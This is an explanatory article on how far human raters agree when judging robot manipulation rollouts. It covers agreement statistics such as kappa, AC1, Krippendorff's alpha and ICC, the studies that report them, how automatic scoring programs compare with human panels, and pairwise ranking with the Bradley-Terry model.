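# Do people agree on what counts as poor execution by a robot?

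## What raters are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

Robotic manipulation covers tasks in which robots handle objects, such as stacking, pouring and wiping. Many current systems run on a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Researchers evaluate a policy by having it attempt a task many times. Each attempt, from start to finish, is a *rollout*, and for most tasks a person has to judge the rollouts. People also judge *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person doing the task through the robot, usually by remote control. Demonstrations become training data, so careless choices about which ones to keep can affect the robot's behavior.

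In one rollout, a robot arm is told to put a cup on a tray. It grips the cup, lifts it and drops it halfway, and the cup lands on its side. The arm goes back, picks the cup up again and sets it upright on the tray.

Most people would say the robot succeeded, because the cup is on the tray, though someone who thinks a drop ends the attempt would disagree. It didn't do the task very well, since it needed two tries and a lot of extra time, but one viewer might admire the recovery while another still holds the drop against it. Whether it was safe depends on facts that have no bearing on the other two judgments. An empty plastic cup falling two centimeters onto a table is harmless, but a mug of hot coffee falling next to somebody's hand is a hazard, even if the robot then places the mug perfectly.

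Raters can be asked to judge *completion*, *execution quality* and *safety*, and any combination of answers is possible. A robot can stop short of a cup without harming anything, or succeed quickly and smoothly while swinging its elbow past a person's face. In *Eval-Actions*, a collection of more than 13,000 recorded robot attempts, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe one policy that places a cup after several retries and abrupt motions and another that places it smoothly. Both get the same success label. The paper's scoring criteria cover completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The researchers count a dropped object as a collision-related event, but they treat such events as evidence about quality and warn against reading them as a safety certificate. The warning is sensible because a video doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezed and may not show who was standing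 nearby.

The simplest judgment a rater can record is the yes-or-no success label. Raters can also score a rollout on a scale. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect), while Liu and colleagues use 1 to 10. A progress percentage records how much of the task the robot completed, so a cup left lying where it fell might be scored 50%. In a pairwise preference, the rater watches two rollouts of the same task and picks the better one. A rubric, if there is one, defines each label or score in writing.

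A success label doesn't record the drop. A score can reflect it, but the rater has to decide how many points to deduct, and two people with the same opinion of the rollout can choose different numbers. A pairwise choice requires no numbers, but it doesn't show whether either rollout was any good.

Scores also tend to mix the questions together. On the five-point scale of Genua and colleagues, a 1 means failure. Liu and colleagues tell their annotators to consider completion first in ambiguous cases, then adjust for other factors. Raters who agree on such a score are partly agreeing about whether the robot failed, which is usually easy to judge.

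### Agreement on yes-or-no labels

Percent agreement, the most obvious measure, is the share of rollouts that two people label the same way, including labels that match by chance. *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data* (Hallgren, 2012) gives the arithmetic for chance agreement. Two raters who choose "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability will agree 50% of the time. If both still choose at random but say "no" 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the cases.

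Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they agree less often than that.

Now suppose two raters label 100 rollouts from a policy that nearly always succeeds:

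| | Rater B: success | Rater B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: success | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater A: failure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 rollouts, but each says "success" 94% of the time, so they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. Suppose the raters instead judge a weaker policy, agree on 45 successes and 45 failures, and disagree on the other ten rollouts. Raw agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.80.

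The table shows the reason for the difference. Of the 11 rollouts that at least one rater called a failure, both raters called only one a failure. These labels are therefore unreliable for finding failures.

Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is a fair measure in such cases. They call the combination of high raw agreement and very low kappa a paradox, and Hallgren describes the low values as unrepresentative. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report an example in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which uses a lower estimate of chance agreement and was 0.88 on the same data. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, prefer the B-statistic.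 On the robot table above, AC1 and B are both 0.89, while kappa is 0.11.

A choice of formula that moves the agreement score from 0.11 to 0.89 deserves some suspicion. In the clinical-trial case, the three evaluators counted 4, 0 and 6 community trials. The high AC1 is a fair summary of agreement on the easy majority of trials, but it doesn't show whether a trial with the rare label was labeled correctly. The same problem arises with robot failures when a policy is good, because failures are then rare.

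Researchers can remedy this by reporting agreement separately for each label, an approach that Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to earlier work by Cicchetti and Feinstein. In the robot example, this gives two percentages that are more useful than any single coefficient. The raters give 188 "success" verdicts between them, of which 178 (95%) match the other rater's, and 12 "failure" verdicts, of which 2 (17%) match.

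Kappa is also unstable when there are few failures. Suppose the raters had agreed on 85 successes and 5 failures, and again disagreed on ten rollouts. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would rise from 0.11 to 0.44 because four rollouts changed from agreed successes to agreed failures. For the clinical trials, the 95% confidence interval around kappa ran from −1 to 1, the entire scale.

Papers often describe a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" agreement and one of 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These bands come from Landis and Koch, who described them as an arbitrary benchmark, according to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of how medical researchers report rater agreement. Hallgren reports that Klaus Krippendorff, a methodologist of content analysis, was stricter and advised discounting conclusions when agreement is below 0.67 and drawing only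 tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

Agreement on pairwise preferences is easier to interpret. If the better rollout is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and ties aren't allowed, chance agreement is 50%. Two judges who make the same choice 75% of the time then have a kappa of 0.5.

### Agreement on scores

Cohen's kappa in its basic form compares two raters and treats every mismatch alike. That's a poor fit for scores, where a 4 against a 5 is a quibble and a 1 against a 5 is a real dispute. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, copes with missing ratings and can weigh a disagreement by its size. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it:

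alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item, and De is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the items. Here too, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at the level of chance.

Alpha depends on how disagreements are weighted. Krippendorff works through an example with four observers and twelve items, in which most disagreements are between neighboring values. For the same ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as mere names, so that any mismatch is a full mismatch, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. An alpha reported without the type of scale is therefore hard to interpret. Alpha also has the same problem as kappa when a label is rare. On the table of 100 rollouts, alpha is 0.12, practically the same as kappa.

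Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of two raters' scores and ignores their size. It ranks each rater's scores from best to worst. With no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a rollout's two ranks and n is the number of rollouts. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). Robotics papers often use it, typically to compare an automatic scoring method with the average human score.

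Spearman's coefficient does not detect differences in leniency. If rater A scores three rollouts 1, 2 and 3, and rater B scores the same three 3, 4 and 5, the coefficient is a perfect 1 because the order is identical, even though the raters never gave the same rollout the same score. A lab that keeps only rollouts scoring 3 or higher as demonstrations would keep one of the three using A's scores and all three using B's.

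The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can catch this. The idea is a simple fraction, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by that variance plus the unwanted kind. (Variance is the usual measure of spread: the average squared distance from the mean.) For robot ratings, the variance of interest is how much the rollouts really differ from each other. The version that matters most here is ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single rater:

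ICC(2,1) = V_rollout / (V_rollout + V_rater + V_rest)

V_rater is the spread in leniency, or how much higher some raters score than others overall. V_rest is the remaining variance. An ICC of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in a single rater's scores reflects differences between rollouts, and 20% reflects the raters.

Leaving V_rater out of the formula gives a "consistency" ICC, which ignores differences in leniency between raters, as Spearman's coefficient does. For the two raters above, the consistency ICC is 1 and ICC(2,1) is 0.33. Ignoring leniency is fine when the scores are used only to rank rollouts that the same people rated, but it is a mistake when there is a pass mark. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of ICC, so readers need to know which form a paper used to interpret a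 result such as "ICC = 0.9".

V_rest combines inattention, as when a rater blinks or presses the wrong key, with taste, as when a rater minds a scraped table more than other people do. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2022) points out that the two can't be separated when each rater scores each item only once. Separating them takes repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. Without those, a low ICC could come from careless raters or from careful raters who want different things from a robot.

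### Why the same raters look worse on successful rollouts

The ICC is a fraction, so it depends on which rollouts the raters see. If the total rater error, V_rater plus V_rest, is set to 1 and the variance between rollouts is 4.56, a single rater's reliability is 4.56 / 5.56 = 0.82. If all the failures are then removed, the remaining rollouts look more alike. If their variance is 1.38, a single rater's reliability falls to 1.38 / 2.38 = 0.58, even though the raters' errors are the same size as before.

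This effect is called *range restriction*. Hallgren illustrates it with ratings of therapists' empathy. At an ordinary clinic, the scores cover the whole scale and agreement is good. At a clinic full of highly trained therapists, nearly everyone gets a 4 or a 5, and agreement drops even though the same coders are using the same scale. The lopsided success labels had a similar problem, because when nearly every rollout succeeds, raters have hardly any variation to agree about.

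The two coefficients, 0.82 for all rollouts and 0.58 for the successful ones alone, come from the rating panel of Genua and colleagues. The variances are illustrative values that reproduce those coefficients. They show that equally careful raters could produce such a drop, but not that these raters did. People may instead be less consistent when they compare one success with another. Checking this would require the actual variances, which papers seldom report.

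Comparing ICCs across studies is risky, because including more failures can raise a study's ICC. Range restriction doesn't justify dismissing the lower figure of 0.58, which is the relevant one when the task is to pick the best of several successful rollouts.

If scores follow a bell curve and raters don't differ in leniency, an ICC of 0.82 means that two raters put a random pair of rollouts in the same order about 81% of the time. At an ICC of 0.58, they do so about 70% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%.

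### What averaging over a panel does

The standard cure for unreliable raters is more raters. Individual errors partly cancel when k people score the same rollout and someone takes the mean, so the error variance in the ICC formula shrinks to 1/k of its size. The result is the panel reliability, ICC(2,k). Written in terms of the single-rater reliability r, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

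When r is 0.58, a panel of three raters has a reliability of 1.74 / 2.16, or about 0.81. A panel of fifteen has a reliability of 8.7 / 9.12, or about 0.95, which matches what Genua and colleagues report for their fifteen raters on successful rollouts. Reaching 0.90 takes seven raters. When r is 0.82, three raters give 0.93 and fifteen give 0.99.

A panel reliability of 0.95 suggests that a second panel of fifteen people from the same pool would produce nearly the same mean scores. The fifteen individuals still disagree as much as they did when the single-rater reliability was reported as 0.58. With enough raters, the panel figure will be high at almost any level of individual disagreement. Even a single-rater reliability of 0.30 becomes 0.87 with fifteen raters. So a paper that reports only the panel figure gives little information about whether people agree.

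Which reliability figure matters depends on how many people will judge each rollout in practice. The panel's figure applies if a lab collects fifteen ratings per rollout, and the single rater's applies if it collects only one.

The formula treats every departure from the mean as error to cancel out, even when it reflects a difference in taste. If half the raters prize speed and the other half gentleness, their average will be stable and another panel drawn from the same population will reproduce it, but few of the raters would have chosen that compromise. A larger panel doesn't settle whether the compromise is the right target for a robot, because that is a decision about whose preferences count.

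### Agreement and correctness

Everything so far compares raters with each other, which doesn't show whether they are right. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement between raters is usually called reliability, and agreement with a trusted standard is called validity. Hallgren warns that coders can agree closely and still fail to measure what they are supposed to.

Raters can agree about a robot's performance and still be wrong. Suppose the only camera looks straight down at the tray, and the cup is resting on the rim, about to tip over. Every rater wrongly says "success", and kappa doesn't reflect the error because it measures only agreement. Adding raters won't help. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that errors differ from person to person, but fifteen people watching the same bad camera angle make the same error.

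Genua and colleagues recorded 360 demonstrations of two tasks, stacking a cube and placing a can in a tray. All of them were judged successful on visual inspection, but an automatic check of the objects' final positions then rejected 13. In five of these, the top cube was out of line with the one beneath it, and in the other eight, the can was off-center against the wall of the tray.

That is under 4% of the demonstrations, and it is debatable whether the inspection was wrong. Somebody chose its tolerance, and a computer estimated the positions from camera images. A person who only wants the can in the tray might be happy with all eight. Still, people who disagree about this can appeal to the distance between the can and where it should be, not just to opinion.

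Completion often has a yardstick of that kind. Safety has one in part, since a sensor can measure force and speed, but only the person next to the robot can report how safe they feel. Execution quality is the weakest of the three in this respect. A stopwatch can time the cup rollout and a motion log can show how jerky it was, but raters must still judge how much a drop should count against a good recovery. Liu and colleagues and Genua and colleagues both use the panel's average score as their reference, so the raters supply both the measurement and the standard for checking it.

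## Panels that score the same recorded rollouts

A panel's average score is a more convincing standard if the panel members broadly agree. Four research groups have had several people judge the same recorded rollouts, and all four report high agreement. When one group recalculated agreement without the failed rollouts, it was considerably lower.

Genua and colleagues had fifteen raters score simulated rollouts of seven tabletop tasks, including stacking a cube, closing a drawer and inserting a peg. Liu and colleagues had ten experts score real-robot recordings from Eval-Actions. *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,400 scores from eight people on ten tasks from LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looked only at successful rollouts, which two engineers sorted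 into high, medium and low quality. A third expert settled their disagreements.

| Study | Raters | Rollouts | Successes | Scale | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genua and colleagues | 15 | 105, simulated | 77% | 1 to 5 | ICC(2,1) 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | Subset of Eval-Actions, real robots | 63% | 1 to 10 | ICC(2,1) 0.88 |
| Xue and colleagues | 8 | 800, simulated | 63% | 1 to 5 | Single-rater correlation 0.821; mean ICC(2,8) 0.951 |
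| Valle and colleagues | 2 | 908, simulated | 100% | 3 levels | "Cohen's Kappa" of 85% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks because it contains several different statistics, and the first three rows all include agreement that a failed rollout was a failure.

### Agreement with and without the failures

Genua and colleagues tested three policies on each of the seven tasks. For each policy and task, they randomly picked four successes and one failure where possible, for a total of 81 successes and 24 failures. They hid which policy had produced each rollout and shuffled the order for every rater.

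Single-rater reliability fell from 0.82 over all 105 rollouts to 0.58 on the 81 successes, and Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.76 to 0.52. Krippendorff advises discounting conclusions drawn from data with an alpha that low.

The researchers conclude that individual raters find it harder to judge quality among successes. That may be true, but range restriction alone could have caused the drop.

The raw scores would show which explanation is right. Rater error makes up 18% of the variance in individual scores (1 − 0.82) over all rollouts and 42% among successes. If the errors are the same size in both sets, the total variance among successes has to be 43% (18/42) of the total variance over all rollouts. If it were 70% instead, the error variance among successes would be about 1.6 times as large as in the full set, and reduced spread would explain only part of the drop.

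The same test can be done in points on the scale, using the *standard error of measurement*. This is the square root of the sum of V_rater and V_rest, and it is roughly how far one rater's score typically lies from the score a very large panel would give. If the error is half a point for both the full set and the successes, the raters are no worse at scoring the successes. Genua and colleagues don't report it for either set, so whether their raters were worse at scoring the successes remains open.

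Even this statistic would need careful interpretation, because a score of 1 on their scale means failure. People who agree that the robot failed will all give it a 1, so the error on failures should be close to zero. If it were exactly zero, the error variance among successes would be 105/81, or about 1.3 times, that of the full set, even if people paid just as much attention to the successes. A better check would have the same people score the successes twice, which would separate carelessness from differences in taste.

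The 0.82 also depends on the researchers' decision to include about one failure for every four successes. If rater error is constant and all failures get the same score, the two published coefficients imply that the same fifteen people would have had a single-rater reliability of about 0.85 if half the rollouts had been failures, and about 0.69 if one in twenty had been. The reliability would differ only because the mix of rollouts did.

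The 0.58 may overstate agreement for some uses because it pools seven tasks. If peg insertions generally look worse than drawer closings, agreement about that difference raises the figure. That agreement doesn't help a lab pick the best of ten peg insertions. Each task had only 8 to 14 successes, too few to estimate that task's reliability separately.

Raters can agree about successful rollouts when the question is concrete enough. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of robots that steer endoscopes, three raters timed successful trials from video. The reliability of a single rater was 0.994 on 48 trials and 0.956 on another 76. Rating how good a rollout was is a different task from timing it, because the rater has to decide how much a wobble matters compared with a crooked placement.

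### What lies behind the high figures

Liu and colleagues report the highest ICC for a single rater, 0.88. Each expert's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the average of the other experts' scores. This agreement is impressive because a ten-point scale leaves plenty of room to disagree.

The researchers helped the experts agree by telling them whether each rollout had succeeded. Without that information, a rater who fails to notice that a cup has tipped over might give an 8 where everybody else gives a 1, and a few mistakes of that size lower an ICC a lot. Supplying the outcome is sensible if the aim is to study execution quality, but the 0.88 is little evidence of how well raters agree when they have to spot the failure themselves.

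The experts evidently judged more than task completion, giving credit for decent failed attempts and marking down clumsy successes, even though they had been told to consider completion first in ambiguous cases. The success label alone correlates only 0.53 with their scores. If every success had scored higher than every failure, the correlation would have been about 0.84, assuming no tied scores. Also, 37.4% of the rollouts were failures but only 23.1% received the lowest score, so more than a third of the failures must have scored above the minimum.

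A correlation of 0.53 means that the outcome label accounts for about 28% of the variance between rollouts. By a rough calculation, removing that share while keeping the raters' errors the same lowers the ICC from 0.88 to about 0.84. This assumes that successes and failures have the same spread and the same rater error, which may well be wrong. Even so, removing the outcome's contribution seems unlikely to lower the ICC to anything near 0.58.

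The high agreement more likely comes from the recordings. Eval-Actions mixes attempts by human operators with attempts by several kinds of policy, and its rated subset includes both by design. Raters can easily tell a practiced operator's smooth motion from a policy's jittery one. Genua and colleagues showed their raters only attempts by policies. The experts may also have had more in common with each other than a typical group of fifteen people, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the videos and how much from the raters.

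Xue and colleagues report a single-rater correlation of 0.821, which measures something different from the 0.82 above. The 0.82 is an ICC(2,1), which counts differences in raters' leniency as error, whereas a correlation ignores them. The 0.821 also comes from an analysis that pools all 800 videos, where raters can agree simply because some tasks go worse than others.

The figure for agreement within tasks is the mean ICC(2,8) of 0.951. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backward gives the reliability of one rater:

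0.951 / (8 − 7 × 0.951) = 0.71

The true average is probably a little higher, because an average of ten panel figures doesn't convert exactly, but it's still less striking than 0.951 and still includes 295 failures. The published figures also don't quite match. Xue and colleagues split the eight raters into halves, compared the halves' average scores and corrected for the smaller group size, which gave a panel reliability of 0.959. By the same formula, a single-rater correlation of 0.821 should give 0.973. The gap is small and could come from using different kinds of correlation, but 0.959 corresponds to only about 0.75 for a single rater.

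The robot succeeded in all 66 rollouts of one of the ten tasks, T4, whereas it failed in 81 of 138 rollouts of another. T4 is therefore the natural place to look for the drop that Genua and colleagues found, but the reliability of an eight-person panel is a poor way to detect it. If a single rater's reliability on T4 were 0.58, the panel's would still be 0.92, only slightly below the average of 0.95.

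The main evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from Valle and colleagues, who report a "Cohen's Kappa" of "85%". All of their 908 rollouts had passed the simulator's success check, so obvious failures can't have inflated the agreement. They spread the labeling over 15 days, with at most 160 videos in a session.

Kappa isn't a percentage, so this could mean a kappa of 0.85 or that the engineers gave the same label 85% of the time. The final labels were 404 high, 197 medium and 307 low. If each engineer used the labels in about those proportions, they would have agreed by chance on 36% of the videos. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.85 would need raw agreement of about 90%. Both readings describe good agreement. Basic kappa is also strict here, because it counts a disagreement between "high" and "medium" as heavily as one between "high" and "low".

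The written criteria probably explain much of this agreement. For picking up an object, a high-quality rollout has no hesitation and no drops, a medium one may have some hesitation or one drop, and a low one has several drops or repeated failed attempts. Two people who count drops will usually get the same number. The policies also often completed the task poorly, with a third of the labels in the lowest category, so the rollouts had plenty of differences in quality for people to agree on.

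But the engineers agreed on how to apply a definition, not necessarily that the definition is right. In one task the robot had to move an object close to another one, and a rollout could be low quality if the object ended up facing the wrong way, however well the arm had moved. Valle and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an open bottle of water might spill, which is a fair point but less convincing for an apple. A person with no instructions might not have cared which way the object faced. There were also only two raters, both engineers, so there is little evidence that a different pair would get the same result.

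The labels make a practical difference. On the pick-up task, the success counts of two policies look fairly close, with 191 for SpatialVLA and 161 for π0. But the engineers labeled 132 of SpatialVLA's successes as high quality, compared with 51 of π0's. A difference that large would hold up despite the disagreement in these labels. When the task was to put one object inside another, π0 succeeded 72 times and SpatialVLA 42 times, but π0 had 25 high-quality successes to SpatialVLA's 24. That difference of one rollout is too small to support any conclusion.

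### What raters respond to

These coefficients don't show what the raters were looking at, but Genua and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing the average rating with three measurements from the simulator. Path length is how far the gripper traveled. Jerk is how quickly its acceleration changed, so shaky motion has high jerk. The third, which they call Q, is their own measure of geometric precision.

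To calculate Q, they first generate 30 scripted demonstrations of a task and find out which relationships between objects stay nearly constant at each stage. When a peg is about to enter a hole, its alignment barely varies between demonstrations. When a cube sits on a target, its rotation about the vertical axis varies a lot, so that rotation apparently doesn't matter. A new rollout loses points only for departing from the relationships that stayed constant, and only beyond a tolerance:

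Q = exp(−c/2) × g

Here c is the average excess deviation, and g is 1 if the objects end up in an acceptable position and 0 if they don't. A rollout that stays within tolerance and ends properly gets a Q of 1.

The table gives the rank correlations with the average human rating among successful rollouts. Positive numbers mean that raters preferred more precise, shorter or smoother executions.

| Task | Successes | Precision (Q) | Shorter path | Lower jerk |
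|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 14 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Place can | 14 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Place sphere | 12 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Poke cube | 12 | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Stack cube | 12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Plug in charger | 8 | 0.87 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Insert peg | 9 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.55 |
| All tasks | 81 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

On the drawer task, raters preferred smooth motion, which makes sense because a drawer runs on rails and needs little alignment. On the peg task, smoother and shorter rollouts tended to get lower ratings, and better-aligned ones got higher ratings. A robot that pauses and corrects itself before pushing the peg in takes a longer, jerkier path, and people seem to accept that if the peg goes in straight.

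This explanation is plausible but rests on very little data. With nine peg insertions, the 95% interval around −0.55 runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.2, so there may be no penalty for smoothness. For the drawer, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. The evidence for a difference between the two tasks is stronger than the evidence for either number, at around 2.4 standard errors, but this is also the most striking contrast out of seven tasks, so it may partly be due to chance.

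Every drawer rollout by one of the policies, ACT, had lower jerk than any by another, Diffusion Policy. The raters didn't know which policy they were watching, but if they liked ACT's rollouts for a reason unrelated to smoothness, the drawer result would still look like a preference for smoothness. The raters also worked from written quality criteria, so their scores partly reflect what they had been asked to look for.

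Valle and colleagues have far more successful rollouts and also find that smoothness matters more in some tasks than in others. For picking up an object, the correlation between low jerk and a better label was 0.53, 0.67 and 0.53 for the three policies. For moving one object near another, it was 0.06, 0.36 and 0.38. Part of the difference comes from the rule about orientation, because a gripper can move smoothly and still leave the object facing the wrong way. When the researchers removed the rollouts marked low for that reason, the three correlations rose to 0.24, 0.48 and 0.41.

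So a single formula for "good motion" is unlikely to match human ratings everywhere. When Valle and colleagues applied their measurements to failed rollouts, some scored extremely well on smoothness because the robot hadn't moved.

### How automatic scores compare with the panel

Labs would like to replace expensive panels with programs that score rollouts automatically. One more human rater is a useful baseline for these programs. A new rater from the same pool should correlate with the panel's average at about the square root of the product of the rater's reliability and the panel's. The figures from Genua and colleagues give √(0.82 × 0.99), or 0.90, over all rollouts and √(0.58 × 0.95), or 0.74, among successes. A perfect program could reach about 0.97 among successes, so noise in the human ratings does little to explain a very low correlation.

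| Automatic score | Tested by | All rollouts | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q (geometric precision) | Genua and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| PRM-as-a-Judge (task progress) | Genua and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (vision-language judge) | Genua and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| BOTScorer (list of faults) | Xue and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| PRM-as-a-Judge (task progress) | Xue and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.22 |
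| RoboJev (probability of success) | Xue and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RoboMeter (learned reward) | Xue and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Genua and colleagues pool all their tasks to calculate correlations, while Xue and colleagues average the correlations within each task, so a gap of a few hundredths between the studies is not meaningful. Both studies show a drop from the third column to the fourth that is too large for this difference in method to explain. The general-purpose scores can often distinguish successes from failures, but they are nearly useless for distinguishing good successes from sloppy ones.

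Qwen3-VL received the same task description and quality criteria as the human raters, and scored each video from 1 to 5. It gave all 14 successful can placements the same score. On the eight successful charger insertions, its scores had a correlation of −0.62 with the panel's, but eight rollouts are too few to show that it ranked them in reverse. Genua and colleagues suggest that the small misalignments that distinguish these rollouts are hard to assess from video. That can't be the full explanation, since the human panel's reliability on the successes was 0.95.

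Qwen3-VL-32B isn't among the strongest models available in late 2026, so this is weak evidence about what the best vision-language judges can do. Xue and colleagues show one successful rollout that three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol in a light setting, judged perfect, even though the researchers' own system detected two faults. But that system still gave the rollout 95.2 out of 100, so calling it perfect is a fairly forgivable mistake, and one example can't settle how newer models perform.

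Both studies tested the progress score, which got 0.25 in one and 0.22 in the other. PRM-as-a-Judge estimates from video how far the task has advanced at each moment, then derives a quality score from the resulting curve. This can catch a robot that stalls or drops something and has to start again, but it is much less suited to a fault that doesn't delay the task. In one example from Genua and colleagues, the gripper drags the bin along while releasing a sphere into it. The sphere still lands in the bin on schedule, so the progress curve looks fine.

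RoboJev predicts whether a rollout succeeded, so the right answer is yes for every successful rollout. Ranking successes isn't its task, and people who use its output as a measure of quality should know that it can't distinguish a well-executed success from a poor one.

BOTScorer does much better by detecting specific faults. A program trained on 1,916 labeled examples checks short stretches of video for faults such as a misplaced object, a bad grasp or a collision, and deducts a fixed number of points for each. Xue and colleagues set the penalties from 4,000 other rollouts, without human ratings. Faults that usually accompany failure carry larger penalties than those from which robots usually recover, and the penalty for a fault is smaller if the rollout succeeds.

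The comparison isn't entirely even. BOTScorer's formula uses the recorded outcome of each rollout, which helps it when successes and failures are mixed. BOTScorer's 0.59 among successes is more meaningful because the outcome can't help there. But its fault detector was trained on labeled robot faults, while the other three programs ran as released. Q also had advantages, since it relies on exact object positions from the simulator and scripted demonstrations of every task.

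Xue and colleagues also fitted the penalties to the human ratings, training three standard prediction methods on some tasks and testing them on successful rollouts from the others. The fitted versions reached pooled correlations of 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.74 for the fixed penalties. They may have done worse because people punish the same fault differently depending on the task, so penalties learned on one set of tasks don't carry over to another. This would fit with what the drawer and the peg suggest. Overfitting is a less likely explanation, because one of the three was a simple linear method with only seven yes-or-no inputs, which has little room to overfit.

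BOTScorer's average correlation with the panel also hides large differences between tasks. Among successes, the correlation was 0.82 on the best task and 0.25 on the worst. On T4, the task with no failures, it was 0.33, the highest of the four programs. There are at least three possible reasons: the 66 rollouts may have been nearly identical, the raters may have disagreed about them, or the program may not have measured what the raters saw. T4's single-rater reliability would help narrow this down, because a program can't be expected to match the panel's scores if the raters barely agree with each other.

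Liu and colleagues found that training a small vision-language model, InternVL3.5-4B, on the panel's scores raised its correlation with the expert scores from 0.01 to 0.80. Their own system, AutoEval-S, reached 0.81. Both results are well above the 0.53 from the success label alone, so the trained models must have learned something about quality. They are still below the 0.91 that each expert achieved against the others. On a type of robot arm that wasn't in the training data, AutoEval-S dropped to 0.71.

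Their headline figure of 0.84 measures the program's agreement with a calculated score, which combines motion data, success, collisions and human scores, with weights tuned to reproduce the experts' rankings. The 0.81 figure compares the program with the experts' own scores. Both figures cover successes and failures together, so they should be compared with the third column of the table above, not the fourth.

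Choosing the wrong measure can change which policy ranks first. Genua and colleagues averaged each automatic score over the rollouts of each of their three policies. Diffusion Policy ranked first on both Q and the progress score. ACT ranked first on Qwen3-VL, path length and jerk, but last on Q.

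## Judges who choose the better of two rollouts

Many evaluators ask judges which of two rollouts was better instead of asking them to score each one. This removes differences in leniency, because a strict judge and a generous one can make the same choice, but it doesn't remove differences in taste.

Choosing between two options seems to help people agree, although the most direct evidence comes from pictures. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares choosing between pairs of images with scoring them for aesthetic quality. Individual annotators' rankings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's consensus when they chose between pairs, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. Some scorers seemed to use the scale very differently, as their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 and their share of 1s and 5s from 10% to 81%. The advantage of choosing is modest, and a picture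 is easier to take in than a video of a robot at work.

### From choices to a ranking

A choice concerns two rollouts, but labs usually want to rank policies. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each policy a strength, and the difference between two strengths sets the probability that one policy's rollout beats the other's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

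Here a and b are the strengths of policies A and B, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose policy A beats policy B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The model puts A's strength ln(75/25) = 1.10 above B's, and B's ln(60/40) = 0.41 above C's. A is then 1.50 above C, so A should beat C about 82% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. With more policies, the results rarely fit together exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely.

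Policy A can have a 75% win rate over policy B because it performs better in three out of four attempts, with anyone watching agreeing on the winner each time. It could also have that win rate if A and B each behave the same way on every attempt and three out of four people happen to like A's style. The model gives the same strengths in both cases, so a clear ranking of policies isn't evidence that the judges agree.

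### RoboArena: one judge beside the robot

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions ran the robots themselves and made 612 comparisons of seven policies. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and hid their identities. The evaluator set up a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy was better, and explained why.

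Evaluators choose the tasks and decide for themselves what "better" means. This freedom produced a much wider range of scenes and tasks than a fixed test would have. But only one person judges each comparison, so the data can't show whether a second person would have made the same choice.

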